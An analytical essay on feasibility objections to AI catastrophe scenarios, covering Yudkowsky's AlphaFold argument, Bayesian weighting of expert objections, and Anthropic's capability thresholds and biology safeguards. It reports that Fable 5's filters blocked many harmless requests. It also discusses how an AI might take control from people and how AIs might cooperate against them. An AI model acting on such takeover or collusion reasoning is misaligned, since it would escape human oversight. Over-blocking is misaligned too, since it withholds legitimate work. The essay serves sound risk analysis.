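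Slow experiments hinder every route that depends on a new technology. They matter much less if an AI uses existing weapons, or if people gradually hand over control because the AI is useful. Harms expects that an AI could win through economic competition or persuasion, neither of which requires a perfect understanding of living cells. A lack of resources is a more general obstacle, since an AI would need them on any of these routes and would start with far fewer than a government has. But an AI that does profitable work can acquire resources openly, so this obstacle is not permanent.

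Understanding AI's other argument may be harder to get around. A person playing chess against a program can avoid humiliation by running a copy of it and playing the moves it suggests. Similarly, if rival companies reach similar abilities within months of one another, an AI that turned against people would face humans advised by AIs almost as capable as itself, which would hinder it on every route. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those other AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another. Whether this obstacle holds therefore depends more on the AIs' goals than on their abilities.

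## How much should past failures count against a new objection?

Defenders of threat scenarios often answer a new objection by pointing to older ones that failed. Yudkowsky did this in a 2023 comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, which argues that even a superintelligent AI would need experiments to design a new kind of self-replicating machine. He replied that the same style of thought would have led someone in 2008 to conclude that a superintelligence probably couldn't solve protein folding.

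The argument is stronger because Yudkowsky says his 2008 claim was modest. He recalls thinking that predicting protein structure was the hardest or least likely step toward molecular machines, and arguing only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold 2 was nowhere near superintelligent, yet it predicted the shapes of most natural proteins, not just ones chosen to be easy. Reasoning that would have rejected even the modest claim was therefore wrong by a wide margin, and Yudkowsky sees little reason to trust it about the next step.

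Yudkowsky made an exception for anyone who had predicted in 2008 that ordinary machine learning would solve folding for natural proteins by finding patterns in an existing database, but that even a superintelligence couldn't design molecular machines. That person would now have "a leg to stand on", though he doubted that any sceptic would have said it. The LessWrong commenter who compared folding with chess in 2012 did make something like the first half of that prediction.

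### What AlphaFold discredits

AlphaFold is a good reply to only one of the essay's two arguments. That argument is that an AI can't replace experiments with simulation, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a large physical system exactly. People said much the same about protein folding, but AlphaFold showed that a good approximation can make the exact calculation unnecessary.

The essay also argues that an AI can't learn how unfamiliar machinery behaves without experimental data. Someone who reasoned this way in 2008 could still have thought a system like AlphaFold was possible, because the Protein Data Bank already held tens of thousands of measured structures.

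Yudkowsky's explanation of why AlphaFold's success was predictable relies on the regularity of natural proteins. This limits what that success can tell us, because the explanation applies fairly well to a machine made of similar proteins but not to one made of hard materials that no organism has ever used.

It's also unclear whether AlphaFold settled the original dispute. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky thought it might not have, because in 2023 nobody was close to predicting how proteins fold when they interact. The reader also argued that such systems struggle most with the last few percentage points of accuracy, and that the remaining errors would add up in a machine that had to work the first time. AlphaFold 3 has since weakened the objection about interactions, but not the one about accumulating errors.

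Finally, the evidence that people made this objection in 2008 is still mostly Yudkowsky's recollection. Another participant in the discussion, who largely shared his intuitions, also remembered the idea of solving protein folding as controversial, but found good examples harder to track down than expected. If few people made the objection, the argument depends on what sceptics would have said, and it's easy to be unfair to them in hindsight.

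### Putting numbers on an expert's "no"

Suppose a step is as likely to be feasible as not, and experts call such steps infeasible 90% of the time when they are infeasible and 60% of the time when they are feasible. The objection is then 1.5 times as likely to appear when it's true as when it's false. This figure, 90/60, is the likelihood ratio.

If these experts assessed 200 steps, half of them feasible, they would object to 90 of the infeasible steps and 60 of the feasible ones. Since 60 of their 150 objections would be wrong, an objection should lower the estimated chance that a step is feasible only from 50% to 40%. If they objected to just 10% of the feasible steps, they would object to infeasible steps nine times as often as feasible ones. Only 10 of their 100 objections would then be wrong, and an objection should lower the estimated chance to 10%.

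The result also depends on how likely the step seemed beforehand.

| Chance that the step is feasible, before the objection | After an objection with a ratio of 1.5 | After an objection with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 7% | 1% |

A defender who starts at 90% and a sceptic who starts at 10% can agree on how reliable experts are and still reach very different conclusions. Some of the disagreement over molecular machines may come from different starting points like these. If so, arguing about AlphaFold won't resolve that part of it.

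We can't get either rate in this calculation from a list of failed objections. The 90% figure is for infeasible steps, which can't appear on such a list. To get the other rate, we would need to know how many feasible steps the experts did not object to, which hardly anyone records. A list of 60 failures might come from 100 feasible steps, making the rate 60%, or from 600, making it 10%. In a fair sample of all objections, the share that turned out wrong would estimate the answer directly, but the 21 objections counted earlier are not a fair sample.

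A single failure can still count for something. Suppose someone thinks experts wrongly object to either 60% or 10% of feasible steps, and considers the two rates equally likely. The average is 35%, so an objection lowers their probability that a step is feasible from 50% to 28%. They then pick a feasible step at random and find that experts had called it infeasible. This is six times as likely under the higher rate, so they should now be about 86% sure of that rate. The next objection would then lower their probability for a step from 50% to only 37%.

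AlphaFold would have roughly this effect if Yudkowsky had picked it at random and if objections to protein folding and to molecular machines were equally reliable. If there is only an even chance that the record of objections to protein folding is evidence about objections to molecular machines, the figure is 33%. If he picked the case because the objection had failed, the effect could be close to zero, since anyone who searches long enough will find a failure even among very reliable experts.

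Past failures can make an objection nearly worthless as evidence, but they rarely turn it into evidence that the step is feasible. That would require experts to be more likely to object to a feasible step than to an infeasible one. Clarke's law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. This can be true only if such scientists object in that way, or if the thing was very likely to be feasible anyway.

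Agreement among experts can matter a lot if they reached their views separately. Ten independent objections with a ratio of 1.5 each would lower a step's probability from 50% to under 2%. If all ten experts are repeating one argument from the same textbook, the probability falls only to about 40%.

### What makes an objection worth more

Since nobody has measured these rates, we have to judge an objection by its content. An objection based on a physical limit usually deserves more weight than one based on what present tools can't do, because tools improve. But the limit has to apply to the actual step in the scenario. The proof that protein folding is NP-hard is as solid as any law of physics, but it misled people because it was about simplified models of folding.

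An objection is also stronger when a measured result supports it. People who doubt that a chatbot can help a beginner with lab work can cite Active Site's trial, which could have found that it does help. Before that trial, their doubt rested mainly on the history of weapons programmes.

If an objector gives a date or describes a result that would refute the objection, other people can score the objector later. Without such scores, nobody can estimate how often experts call feasible steps impossible. Being specific also prevents the objector from retreating to a weaker claim after a surprise, but it doesn't make the objection any more likely to be true.

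Whether the step has a substitute affects only how much a true objection matters to the scenario.

The table compares the 2012 argument from complexity, which failed for natural proteins, with the essay on molecular machines, whose main objection has not been refuted.

| | Folding is NP-hard, so rapid improvement is unlikely (2012) | An AI can't build new self-replicating machines without leading laboratories (2023) |
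|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A theorem, but about simplified models | No known law forbids it, but the necessary data don't exist |
| Date | None | "At least several more years" |
| What would change the objector's mind | Not stated | Five listed developments |
| Measured result | None | None cited |
| Substitute for the step | Approximate prediction | Easier ways to cause a catastrophe, but not to do without people |

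The five developments are more automated factories, better humanoid robots, further research on molecular machines, biotechnology that can make networks of cells perform tasks, and quantum computers that could replace some of the experiments. The essay's author thought the last unlikely. Robots and automated laboratories have improved a good deal since 2023, although Ginkgo's laboratory still needed its staff. The objection is therefore nearly due for the review its author recommended.

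The author concedes that there are probably much easier ways to kill everyone, and that an AI could take control by using people against one another. But an AI that killed everyone in one of those easier ways would have nobody to supply it with chips and electricity. So even if the objection is right, it rules out only the scenarios in which an AI can quickly do without people.

This objection deserves more weight than the 2012 one did, but less than a proven limit. AlphaFold showed that clever approximation can overcome a shortage of computing power, but not how to overcome a shortage of data. The weakest part of the objection is its timing, because "several more years" is too vague to score easily.

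### Deciding before anyone knows

A convincing objection doesn't always settle what to do. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it's worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. An objection that lowers the chance that a step is feasible from 50% to 10% may therefore still leave the precaution worthwhile.

AI developers face this problem whenever they release a model, because their safety policies depend on judging what it can't yet do. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, worked in May 2025. A model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

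Anthropic had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the stronger safeguards. It couldn't tell whether its next release, Claude Opus 4, needed them, so it applied them. They included automated filters on a narrow class of dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold for needing them. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model can't do something, which is the reverse of how public arguments about AI risk usually work.

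The rule only works if the tests could show danger. In one planning exercise, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as a comparison group, and Anthropic had set its threshold for serious concern at five times. The comparison group had scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. If 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have reached it.

Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out a need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's policy didn't publicly define ASL-4 at the time, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it by then. Without a public definition, outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim.

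Anthropic adopted a new policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that a model either has or hasn't crossed, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop.

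Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Within about a year, the company's view of whether its models could give dangerous help with known weapons had gone from "no" to "we can't tell" to "probably". This is a company's judgement about its own models, not an effect measured in a laboratory, but it suggests that a judgement of "not yet" can go out of date within a model or two.

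### "Not yet" in 2026

CB-2 is now the disputed threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5*, which reports the model's safety tests, put the related Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold's definition in August, so "below CB-2" may mean something slightly different since then.

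In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model. Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Although Anthropic believed the model couldn't do this step, it took the precaution of releasing it with the expanded biology safeguards used for Fable 5, which go beyond those on models it considers clearly less capable.

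*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, explains why it is easier to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold than that it has. Nobody can ethically test whether a model can help someone make a weapon from start to finish. A company needs evidence about the whole process to say that a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it can say that the model hasn't by pointing to one missing part. Feasibility objections to threat scenarios use the same reasoning and have the same weakness, which is that a person might supply the missing part.

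The essay proposes warning levels below CB-2, tied to things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much a person has to correct. The company would have to commit to these levels in advance and justify any decision not to strengthen its safeguards. That would leave it much less room to decide after seeing the results, though the essay doesn't specify where the levels should be.

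Outsiders have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the evidence for them. *Review of the CB risk determination* accepts that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but notes that the judgement relied heavily on expert evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. On an automated test of RNA design, the review estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. Anthropic also disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, though it had arranged such checks in other areas. Even those checks can have a narrow purpose. For example, METR (2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research, and wrote that its work "was not meant to verify" compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

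The latest judgement concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and another involving rare earths. In each case, most participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

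The estimate of time saved had nearly doubled since September, but the feasibility scores were still low, so the conclusion depends on which result counts. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. Unless it does, nobody can tell how close the model came to CB-2.

Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would give warning of a sudden jump. Each model is a little better than the last, so each time it seems safe to conclude that this improvement wasn't the decisive one. But at some point somebody will find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and Mowshowitz was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". That could happen after a release, if users discover a better way to work with a model that has already passed its tests. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation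 in its analysis of misalignment, writing that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz also approved of releasing a model but warned that the process behind the decision was "breaking down". A run of correct decisions is weak evidence that the process would catch a jump, because none of those models seems to have made one.

Stronger safeguards for every model would be one answer, but they also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a compromise for the 5.2 models. Anyone can use Fable, which has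 strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. If the judgement about CB-2 is wrong, Fable still has some protection, and the risk from Mythos depends more on how well Anthropic chooses its customers.
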